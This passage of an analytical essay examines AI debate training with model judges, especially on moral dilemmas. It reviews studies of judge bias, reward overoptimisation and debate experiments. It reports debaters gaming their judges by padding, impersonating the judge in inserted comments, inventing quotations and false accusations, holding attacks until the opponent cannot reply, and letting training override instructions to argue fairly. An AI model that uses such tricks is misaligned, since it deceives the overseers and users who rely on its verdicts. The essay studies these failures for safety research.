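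Under either explanation, the reward depends more on which side a debater has than on how well it argues. People would probably agree with the judge about the bribe, but if its verdicts come from a leaning of its own, it could reward an answer that most people reject.

### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

A judge's own leaning would matter most on questions that divide people. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 such questions, including 143 moral dilemmas, and gave them to five models, which are now also old. Where the researchers had data on human answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

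Each model first answered the questions directly, with "debatable" or a similar reply as an option. It then judged short cases for the two sides, either by comparing them or by scoring each separately from 0 to 10. Finally, it judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. A tie or equal scores counted as neutral. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of neutral responses to moral dilemmas, relative to the model's direct answers.

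| Model | Comparing two cases | Scoring each case | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −45 | +13 | −57 |
| GPT-4o | −54 | −42 | −53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −34 | −4 | −30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −58 | −28 | −3 |
| Mistral 7B | −69 | −58 | −67 |

A model that calls a dilemma debatable in conversation will therefore often pick a winner when it judges a debate about it. The two responses can be consistent, because a judge can rate one side as better argued without treating the moral question as settled. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges responded to reasoning and presentation. When the researchers replaced the arguments with just "yes" and "no", GPT-4o became extremely neutral, which is hard to explain if a moral leaning alone decides its verdicts.

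The researchers also varied which models debated before each judge. Across all types of question, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whoever was debating, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%. Changing the debaters never moved a judge's tie rate by more than seven percentage points. The researchers conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the arguments, but tie rates don't show which side a judge favours. They do show that some judges treat questions as open more often than others, and that this depends mostly on the judge rather than the debaters. Haiku called ties least often of the five judges. It also judged Carro and colleagues' debates, where it couldn't call a tie.

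Allowing ties would make the reward less one-sided on divided questions, but a tie matches the spread of human answers only if people split evenly. A judge could also match an even split without ties by siding with each debater in half of its repeated verdicts. On the tasks with data on human answers, Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges with the most consistent verdicts were the furthest from the human spread.

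## How reward training acts on a biased judge

A judge's bias can change the verdict in a debate. When that verdict is used as a training reward, the bias also changes what the debaters write in later debates. A simple model of the judge shows how large this effect can be and why it depends on the kind of bias.

### A formula for the judge

Call the two debaters A and B. The probability that the judge sides with A is:

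P(A wins) = σ(quality difference + length bias + order bias + moral leaning)

σ is again the logistic function. Each term is in log-odds and positive when it favours A. A total of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, and adding 0.9 multiplies A's odds by about 2.5. The quality difference is how much more convincing people would find A's argument than B's. Because the judge stands in for people, the other terms cover only the judge's preferences that people don't share.

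Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, use the same formula without the moral term. They prove that a judge's verdicts alone, however many are collected, can't separate quality from length bias. Adding 0.9 to the quality of every long speech and subtracting 0.9 from the length bias leaves every predicted verdict unchanged.

Swapping the speaking order isolates a judge's order bias, and writing the same content at two lengths isolates its length bias. A moral leaning can't be isolated this way, because turning an argument for keeping a patient's secret into an argument for revealing it changes the content.

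### From reward to behaviour

If A's reward is r, B's is 1 − r. Averaged over many verdicts, r equals the probability in the formula above. Many training methods also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the model maximises:

average reward − β × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. It is zero if nothing has changed. A small β makes drifting cheap. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

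new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total, so r − β log(new/old) must be the same for every output. Rearranging this gives the exponential in the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the same result appeared in statistical physics and control theory long before language models.

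Small differences in reward can have large effects. If one speech earns 0.1 more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7 when β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.01.

The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't reach the ideal solution, a small β tends to concentrate the model on a few successful outputs. Debaters might then repeat a handful of winning arguments. The formula also treats the opponent as fixed, but in debate training the opponent is learning too.

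### Example: padding

Suppose that 300 extra words add 0.9 to a speech's log-odds without improving the argument. This number is invented, but it is smaller than the 1.3 to 1.8 that Xu and colleagues estimated for three inexpensive judges when factual answers included empty elaboration. If the arguments are equally good, the debater's chance of winning is:

| | Opponent is concise | Opponent pads |
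|---|---|---|
| Debater is concise | 50% | 29% |
| Debater pads | 71% | 50% |

Padding raises a debater's chance of winning by 21 percentage points whatever the opponent does, so the incentive to pad doesn't weaken as padding spreads. If 10% of speeches are padded at the start, the formula gives 48% after training with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and 88% with β = 0.05. With no penalty, every speech ends up padded.

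Once both sides pad, each wins half the time, as before training, and the only lasting change is that the speeches are 300 words longer. The win rate does not reflect this change, and it would not reflect worse damage either. If padding also obscures the argument and lowers quality by 0.5, a debater who pads still gains 0.4 overall and wins 60% of debates against a concise opponent. Both debaters therefore learn to write speeches that people find less convincing, and the win rate returns to 50%.

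Padding can be very easy to learn. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had a model judge compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers under different prompts with its ordinary answers. The win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. Some of the extra detail may have been useful. Under the paper's formula for the judge, the effect of length levels off as the difference in length grows, so padding would eventually stop raising the win rate.

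### Example: a preference for inaction

Suppose the judge prefers inaction by 0.8 log-odds. In the confidentiality case, this favours the side arguing that the doctor should stay silent rather than warn the partner. When the two arguments are equally good, that side wins 69% of the time.

Debaters who choose their own side can learn to choose silence. Suppose they start out choosing silence and warning equally often, and the opponent must always take the other side. Choosing silence then earns 0.69 and choosing to warn earns 0.31. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of choosing silence by exp(0.38/0.1), or about 45, so the trained debaters choose it 98% of the time.

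The effect is smaller under the original rules, where both debaters choose freely and may agree. If both choose silence, each earns 0.5, which halves the advantage of silence to 0.19.

| β | Choose silence, opponent must disagree | Choose silence, both choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Unless the penalty is strong, the trained debaters are more one-sided than the judge. This would happen even if the judge's verdicts matched the human split exactly. If people and the judge both split 60–40 in favour of silence, debaters with β = 0.1 and an opponent who must disagree would choose silence 88% of the time.

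*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a single outcome, and the drift penalty only resists this push. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model gives answers in proportion to their rewards. In the 60–40 example, the debaters would then choose silence 60% of the time. With the biased judge, they would choose it 69% of the time, copying the judge's leaning without amplifying it.

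### When the sides are assigned

Assigning the sides prevents the debaters from drifting towards arguing for silence, but the judge still rules for silence in 69% of evenly argued debates. Anyone who uses its verdicts as moral answers will therefore get answers biased towards silence.

A strong leaning can also affect how the debaters argue, because it nearly settles the result in advance and so weakens the reward for arguing well. With a neutral judge, improving an argument by 0.5 log-odds raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62%. With a judge that has a leaning of 3 log-odds, the same improvement adds less than three percentage points for either side.

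The disfavoured side also has a reason to gamble. Suppose the debater arguing for warning the partner can make a bold claim that is equally likely to help or hurt its case by 1.5 log-odds. Making the claim raises its average chance of winning from 31% to 38%. The same gamble would lower the favoured side's average chance from 69% to 62%. Irving and colleagues point out that a losing Go player similarly gambles by starting a large fight. They worry that a losing debater might risk a misleading argument, and suggest that graded scores could discourage this.

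### Which biases change the winning answer

When both debaters can equally exploit a judge's presentation bias, such as a preference for padded arguments, its effects on the verdict cancel out. The better-argued answer still wins more often, but training makes the arguments worse. The effects of a moral leaning can't cancel out, because only one debater defends the answer the judge favours.

A presentation bias also changes which answer wins if only one role can exploit it. Suppose one debater proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and only the critic can gain from padding. The critic then wins 71% of evenly argued debates, so the judge rejects too many proposals. If the side arguing for warning the partner always speaks last, a bias towards the last speaker has the same effect as a moral leaning towards warning. Assigning roles at random prevents this link between role and answer.

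The two debaters may not be equally able to exploit a judge's bias. For instance, if one answer can be supported by a longer list of considerations, a judge biased towards long lists will favour that answer even when both debaters write as much as they can.

### Where more training starts to hurt

These examples compare behaviour before and after training, but results can improve during training before they get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in models that followed written instructions, without any debate. Human verdicts were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against those, and tracked the gold model's scores for the language models' outputs.

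They compared two ways of optimising. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the small reward model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of KL, the gold scores followed these curves, measured from a starting score of zero:

Best-of-n: R = d(g − h·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(g − h·log d)

The constant g reflects the initial gain, and h reflects how quickly overoptimisation erodes it. Researchers have to fit both separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, g − 2hd, is zero, which is at d = g/(2h). The reinforcement learning curve has slope g − h·log d − h, so it peaks when log d = g/h − 1.

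| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | g/2h | exp(g/h − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | g²/4h | h × exp(g/h − 1) |
| Distance where all the gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If g = 1 and h = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 answers. With more answers to choose from, the selected answer gets worse on average, even though its score from the small reward model keeps rising.

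Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. Random errors alone would slow the improvement but not reverse it. In one of their examples, longer answers in the training data are always better, so a reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences. Correcting for length in that training did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

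Larger reward models had a smaller h, so they tolerated more optimisation. The drift penalty kept models from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

They also calculate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh human labels. If training covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with new labels at each stage, the final gold score is h × d × log k higher than with a frozen judge, assuming that g and h stay the same throughout.

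These models were from the GPT-3 generation, and the researchers thought the curves might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate the judge. The curves' general shape is therefore more useful for debate than any particular number.

### Why the peak is invisible in ethics

Kenton and colleagues had reference answers in mathematics, so they could see accuracy falling while the judge's reward was still rising. They point out that without such answers, nobody can tell when to stop training.

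For the doctor's dilemma, the judge's reward is the only score available during training. It corresponds to the small reward model's score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which kept rising after the gold-standard score had peaked. The reward is even less informative in debate, because two copies of the same model can each keep winning half their debates whether their arguments improve or deteriorate. It also can't show which value of β is best, since that depends on where the peak is.

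Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards substantially, the debate is probably not favouring true answers. This check would miss a judge's moral leaning, because the leaning favours the same answer in both orders. Finding the peak in a moral debate requires human verdicts on debates from several points in training.

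### An opponent as a check

Debate protects against tricks better than training against a judge alone, because the opponent earns reward by exposing them. Suppose a debater invents an infection rate, which adds 0.9 to its log-odds of winning. If nobody notices, the debater wins 71% of otherwise evenly matched debates. If the opponent exposes the false figure and the judge penalises it, leaving the debater 1.5 log-odds behind, the debater wins only 18%. Inventing the figure therefore lowers the debater's overall win rate below 50% if the opponent exposes it more than 40% of the time.

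Whether training discourages lying depends on how the judge punishes it. If the judge only ignores a false number once it is exposed, the debater's chance of winning returns to 50%, and it has lost nothing by trying. Kovařík and Carey therefore assume that the opponent can point out a lie and that the judge can test and penalise it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a stricter rule, under which judges automatically vote against any debater caught lying. If the judge punishes without checking, debaters can hack it in a different way, by winning debates with false accusations.

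The opponent also has to be strong enough to find the trick. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters so that neither can tell lies the other can't refute. Even then, the opponent needs enough time to reply. Kovařík and Carey describe misleading points that take one turn to raise and several to answer, which lets a dishonest debater stall until the judge runs out of patience.

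Some questions also have one answer that is harder to defend. Suppose the doctor may tell the partner only if the risk is serious, the patient refuses to do so, and no gentler option exists. The debater arguing for disclosure has to establish all three conditions, while the other needs to cast doubt on only one. Kovařík and Carey show that when a question depends on more facts than an honest debater has turns to present, the wrong answer can win even if both debaters play perfectly.

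Some evidence suggests that an opponent helps on questions with checkable answers. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested best-of-n selection without training on a small set of coding problems. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no clear difference, so an untrained critic may be enough. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics training, however, critics that did not train alongside the solver failed to help.

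The theoretical guarantees also rely on checkable answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, under a suitable protocol, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even with limited computing power. The result assumes a verifier that reliably follows the protocol.

A moral leaning is harder to counter than a false claim, because the favoured debater may not have said anything untrue. The opponent can argue that the judge gives inaction too much weight, but this works only if argument can change the judge's weighting. Otherwise, with a leaning of 0.8, a case for warning the partner that would win 69% of debates before a neutral judge wins only half of them before this one.

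The check disappears when the debaters agree. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and both debaters choosing freely, each ends up choosing silence 87% of the time. If they choose independently, both defend silence in about three-quarters of debates, leaving nobody in those debates to argue for warning the partner.

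## What debaters learned in training runs with model judges

Researchers have trained debaters in only a few published experiments, all on reading comprehension or mathematics. No published run appears to have rewarded debaters for winning a model judge's moral verdicts. The existing runs are still informative because some of what debaters learn depends more on the judge than on the subject.

Early results were modest. In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for one of two answers about a passage that the judge could not read. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The debaters became more convincing, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger ones.

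*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used similar questions. Its judge had learned from people's verdicts on earlier debates and stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with models that had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training the consultants brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the passage as before, while 98% of the quotations in a trained consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

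The debaters' skills carried over to a judge they had not trained against. Win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Both judges came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so the correlation doesn't rule out tricks that work on both. Arnesen and colleagues also found little sign that rebuttals mattered, since the judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply.

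### Mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained much stronger models on harder questions. They compared three ways of rewarding Alice, the debater that writes the solution.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

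Adding Bob, the critic, closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, an absolute gain of only two points. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they admit this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

More importantly, without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off. The peak figures make the solver without a critic look better than it should, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the best moment in each run, which nobody could do on moral questions.

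The researchers also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong solutions. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.63. If Alice learns to make wrong solutions more convincing, so that the judge accepts 74 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.34. Alice's average reward rises from 0.82 to 0.94, although it solves no more problems. These numbers are invented, but the runs without a critic followed this pattern. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer.

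Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against earlier and later versions of its opponent, because win rates can't show whether two debaters are still learning. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. This test doesn't require known correct answers, so it would also work in moral debates. But it would measure only how good each debater is at winning, not whether people would find its arguments better.

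### What the solver learned on its own

Without a critic, Alice showed the clearest judge hacking in these experiments. It began impersonating the judge or Bob in comments inserted into its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Alice also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

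The judge's behaviour also changed, even though its weights were frozen. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating Alice's steps and accepting claims that Alice had not justified. A frozen judge can therefore become less careful during training because the text it reads has changed.

When Bob took part, Alice's solutions late in training did not show the same hacking, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that empty reassurance does little to persuade a judge who reads a specific objection right after it.

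### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs with no limit on length, Bob exploited a different weakness, the judge's verbosity bias. Its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every question. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy then collapsed. They restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

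The limit on answer length has to be a fixed number of words. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which trained a model on moral arguments, instead penalised each answer for being longer than the model's other answers to the same dilemma. This removed the reward for being the longest in the group, but the answers could still get longer together, and the average rose from 780 words to 1,078.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits have a drawback, since a critic may need more than 100 words to explain a subtle mistake. This drawback could be greater in ethics. A hundred words is enough to state that patients must be able to trust their doctors, but hardly enough to explain why that principle has an exception when a patient's partner is at risk, answer the obvious objection and say where the exception ends.

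Limiting length did not make Bob honest either. One version of Bob's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against Alice, produced the same behaviour. The reward overrode the instructions, so asking moral debaters to argue fairly is unlikely to work if unfair arguments win.

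Bob settled on two strategies. It pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, as a critic should. It also complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. On mathematics problems, these complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes. Moral dilemmas are full of real ambiguities, such as how serious the infection is and whether the partner already knows, so Bob would have much more to complain about.

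Kenton and colleagues also tried to train a critic, Bob, to tell the judge the truth. They froze Alice and used the correct answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved only slowly. When they rewarded Bob for classifying the solutions as good or bad itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, so its trouble was in convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

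Other changes to the game did not help. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking than judging solutions one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. Both results are a little worrying for moral debates, where the judge usually compares two cases and a draw is sometimes the sensible verdict.

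### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. Without a critic, Alice quickly hacked this judge. Adding Bob's critique helped, and giving Alice a rebuttal helped more, so that her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy in the ordinary two-turn debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, a rebuttal made no improvement.

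Bob mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge. It invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and added bold type and capital letters. These critiques easily swayed the judge in the two-turn debates. When Alice had a rebuttal, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge seemed to return to the mathematical details. A rebuttal may therefore work by letting someone contradict a false claim, even if the contradiction is just as rude.

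*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found less benefit from rebuttals on code and logic tasks, where debate worked about as well without them. But this experiment involved no training, so the critics had not learned to bluff and there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

A more troubling result came from a second team's mathematics runs, also from 2026, in which two copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters debated before a much smaller Llama judge. One copy proposed a solution and the other criticised it. The solutions improved throughout training and ended up better than those from training with the judge alone, though not as good as those from training on correct answers. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

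The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In a longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice. It learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and attack it in its second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The harsh critiques also swayed a stronger judge, but more slowly. The researchers ran each version only once and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison, so the improvement in solutions is less certain than the change in the critic's behavior.

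Differences between the two teams' experiments could explain why one judge stayed reliable and the other did not. Kenton and colleagues used a stronger judge and a fixed word limit for critiques. They also note that, before training, the Qwen model could solve most of the problems it was given, which they think led the other team to handicap it by restricting its reasoning.

But the solutions improved in both experiments, even though the verdicts got worse in one of them. This is possible because training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. The judge doesn't have to be right about each solution, as long as it accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones. The following numbers are illustrative, with 80% of solutions correct:

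| | Before the critic turns harsh | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 42% |

The judge is mostly right at first but later is wrong more than half the time. A correct solution still gets a higher reward than a wrong one, so the proposer keeps learning to solve problems.

This stops working if critiques are too harsh. Suppose a correct solution starts with log-odds of +1 and a wrong one with −1, so the judge accepts them 73% and 27% of the time. If a harsh critique lowers both log-odds by 4, the acceptance rates fall to 4.7% and 0.7%. With eight verdicts per debate, a correct solution would get no votes 68% of the time and a wrong one 95% of the time. In most comparisons, neither solution would have any votes, so the proposer would learn nothing. This may be partly why accuracy collapsed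 when Bob had no length limit.

On a moral question, the same arithmetic preserves the judge's ranking of the answers. A judge that preferred silence to warning the partner would probably still prefer silence after the critic turned harsh, and the proposer would learn to recommend it. But the ranking could change if harsh critiques damage one answer more than the other. For example, it may be easier to write an alarming attack on a doctor who breaks a confidence than on one who keeps quiet.

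### When only the first answer matters

Kenton and colleagues defend Bob's conduct. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who should argue the case as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and accept that he may lie. They care about whether the pressure from Bob makes Alice's answer correct and aligned.

One of their experiments supports this. They told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, and he kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates, so a dishonest critic can still help produce a good solver in mathematics.

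The defence is weaker in ethics because people often want the argument as much as the answer. A doctor who asks whether to warn a patient's partner needs to know which considerations decide the matter, both to explain the decision to the patient and to notice if the facts change. Alice's first answer does contain reasoning, but the judge in the mathematics runs decided only whether the final answer was correct, and Kenton and colleagues note that a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Such an answer is still useful in mathematics, but a moral recommendation that rests on bad reasons gives people little cause to follow it.

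When the trainers assign the sides, there is no separate first answer to keep, and habits like Bob's would be part of the finished product.

The defence also relies on being able to check that the first answer improved. Kenton and colleagues could tolerate Bob's bluffing because they could see Alice's accuracy, but a moral debate has no equivalent measure.

### The opponent as a brake

Two cheaper experiments help to explain what the critic contributes. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n tests covered 28 questions in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, a Claude model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about 500 dollars. The researchers could then calculate what any amount of selection would do. If N solutions are in order from worst to best by the judge's score, best-of-n picks the one in place r with probability:

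(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, a random choice picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time, and best-of-10 picks it 18% of the time.

Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on coding and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, so an extra turn doesn't reliably help even on questions with right answers. Some of the benefit of a longer debate could come from the extra text, so the researchers also let the solver think on its own for up to the same length. Debate still did better on coding and puzzles, but thinking alone did better on proofs.

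Weaker optimisation probably explains why an untrained critic was enough in these tests but not in Kenton and colleagues' training. Best-of-10 moves a model only slightly from where it started, so an untrained critic is still adequate. Thousands of training steps let the solver learn what a fixed critic misses and exploit it on every question. Arcadia Alignment's researchers suspect that training the critic may start to help only once the solver has begun to exploit an untrained one.

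A remake of the 2018 pixel game produced similar results. The judge saw 4 of the 36 squares in an image, and the researchers varied how skillfully the players chose them. With a frozen judge and a single player, accuracy at identifying the image fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images as the player got better at choosing squares. Adding an opponent kept accuracy close to what the same judge achieved by averaging over random squares, but rarely much above it. When the researchers trained the judge to expect selected evidence, debate had no meaningful advantage over a single player.

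The researchers conclude that the opponent acts mostly as a regulariser, stopping a model from drifting into strategies that fool the judge. It helped the judge see little that it couldn't have seen already. Images leave little room for argument, so debate in words may do more. But if an opponent only prevents drift, debate training on moral questions would at best keep debaters close to the judge's original moral views, including its leaning.

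### A stronger judge is not a safe check

For tasks with no right answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small judge and using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar setup on general instructions, without debate. They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, trained other models against the small judges, and then used the large judge to score those models' responses.

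When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the result was ordinary overoptimisation, with the models earning nearly perfect scores from the small judges while the large judge's scores fell. Bigger judges only delayed this, and a drift penalty did not prevent it. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's scores rose along with theirs, so training appeared to succeed.

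The researchers read about 100 outputs from one of the highest-scoring models. The outputs consistently failed to do what the user had asked and were written to win over the judge. They misled the large judge even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against the pattern. They also misled GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training and preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Anyone relying on either judge would have wrongly concluded that a small model had become an excellent writer.

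Before training, a judge without reasoning agreed with the large judge slightly more than a smaller judge with reasoning did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet training against the judge without reasoning lowered the large judge's scores, while training against the smaller judge with reasoning raised them. A judge's agreement with a standard before training is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

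*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that on grade-school mathematics, too, tricks that worked on one judge worked on others. A Qwen model generated answers, judged them and learned from its own verdicts, with no opponent. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was much smaller when the model could reason and got most answers right. Still, a panel of judges from three companies accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three judges had to agree.

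Zhou's remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer without committing first had not helped. Committing first works because the judge can usually solve grade-school problems. A judge of moral debates could also commit first, but it would then compare the debaters with its own moral opinion. It would be harder to fool but also harder to persuade, which would strengthen any moral leaning it had.

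### The nearest runs on moral questions

Nobody seems to have tried training debaters on moral questions. Kenton and colleagues list value judgments among the tasks that most need debate, but leave them to future work. The cost of training doesn't explain the gap, since the Qwen runs cost about $250 per 100 steps, with 512 debates in each step. It is harder to know whether a run on moral debates has worked than to pay for one.

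*Consistency Is Not Validity* comes closest to training debaters with a model judge. It used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels for training, and a program checked that no one could fulfil both conflicting duties in any of them. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 comparisons, and learned to write more like the winners. The reward was for the quality of the argument, not for a moral verdict. Because one model both wrote and judged, training changed the judge as well as the writer.

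The model learned to sound decisive. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and they were more strongly linked to reward than any other feature of style the researchers tracked. Words that introduce reasons and concessions, such as "because" and "though", became rarer. On everyday advice questions, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. "May" and "might" also became more common, so the researchers describe the style as decisive rather than dogmatic.

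The model's judgment did not improve to match. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also became a less decisive judge, reaching no consistent preference on 47.3% of pairs of human-written arguments, up from 33.5% before training. A frozen judge would not become less decisive, but might well reward the same style. The evidence comes from one small model with one run of each version, and nobody showed the trained model's arguments to people.

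*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) also used a model judge to assign a moral reward. Its models played a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their moral reasoning. The judge's criteria included consistency with a duty-based ethical theory, and the researchers did not check its scores against human moral judgments. The models did not debate, so the experiment can't show how a debate opponent would affect what they learn.

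### What would carry over to moral debates

These tricks would probably carry over to ethics, because long critiques, emphatic language, impersonating the judge and saving an attack for the last speech don't depend on mathematics. They may be easier to learn there, since collections of dilemmas are small. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of their questions, the models learned faster, but their mathematical skills carried over less well to new questions. Their ability to convince the judge carried over better, perhaps because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every question. A few hundred dilemmas could therefore be enough to teach a debater to win over a judge, even if they are too few to teach it anything about ethics.

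A critic's ability to expose false statements should carry over to the factual claims in a moral debate, but not to disagreements about how much weight each consideration deserves.

The gains in accuracy depend much more on having right answers. The judge in the mathematics runs could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it had some ability to tell a real mistake from an invented one. Kenton and colleagues also cite a study by Elasky and colleagues that involved no training, in which debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It is hard to say what "better" would mean for a moral critic, unless it means better at predicting what people would decide.

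Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction until Alice was solving problems about as well as usual. They suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This is one of the most hopeful results, but it also seems the least likely to transfer to moral debate. There, the easier way to win may be to defend the judge's preferred answer, so training could override a debater's instructions just as effectively but lead it to the judge's opinion instead.

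## Whether human judges reject what wins over a model judge

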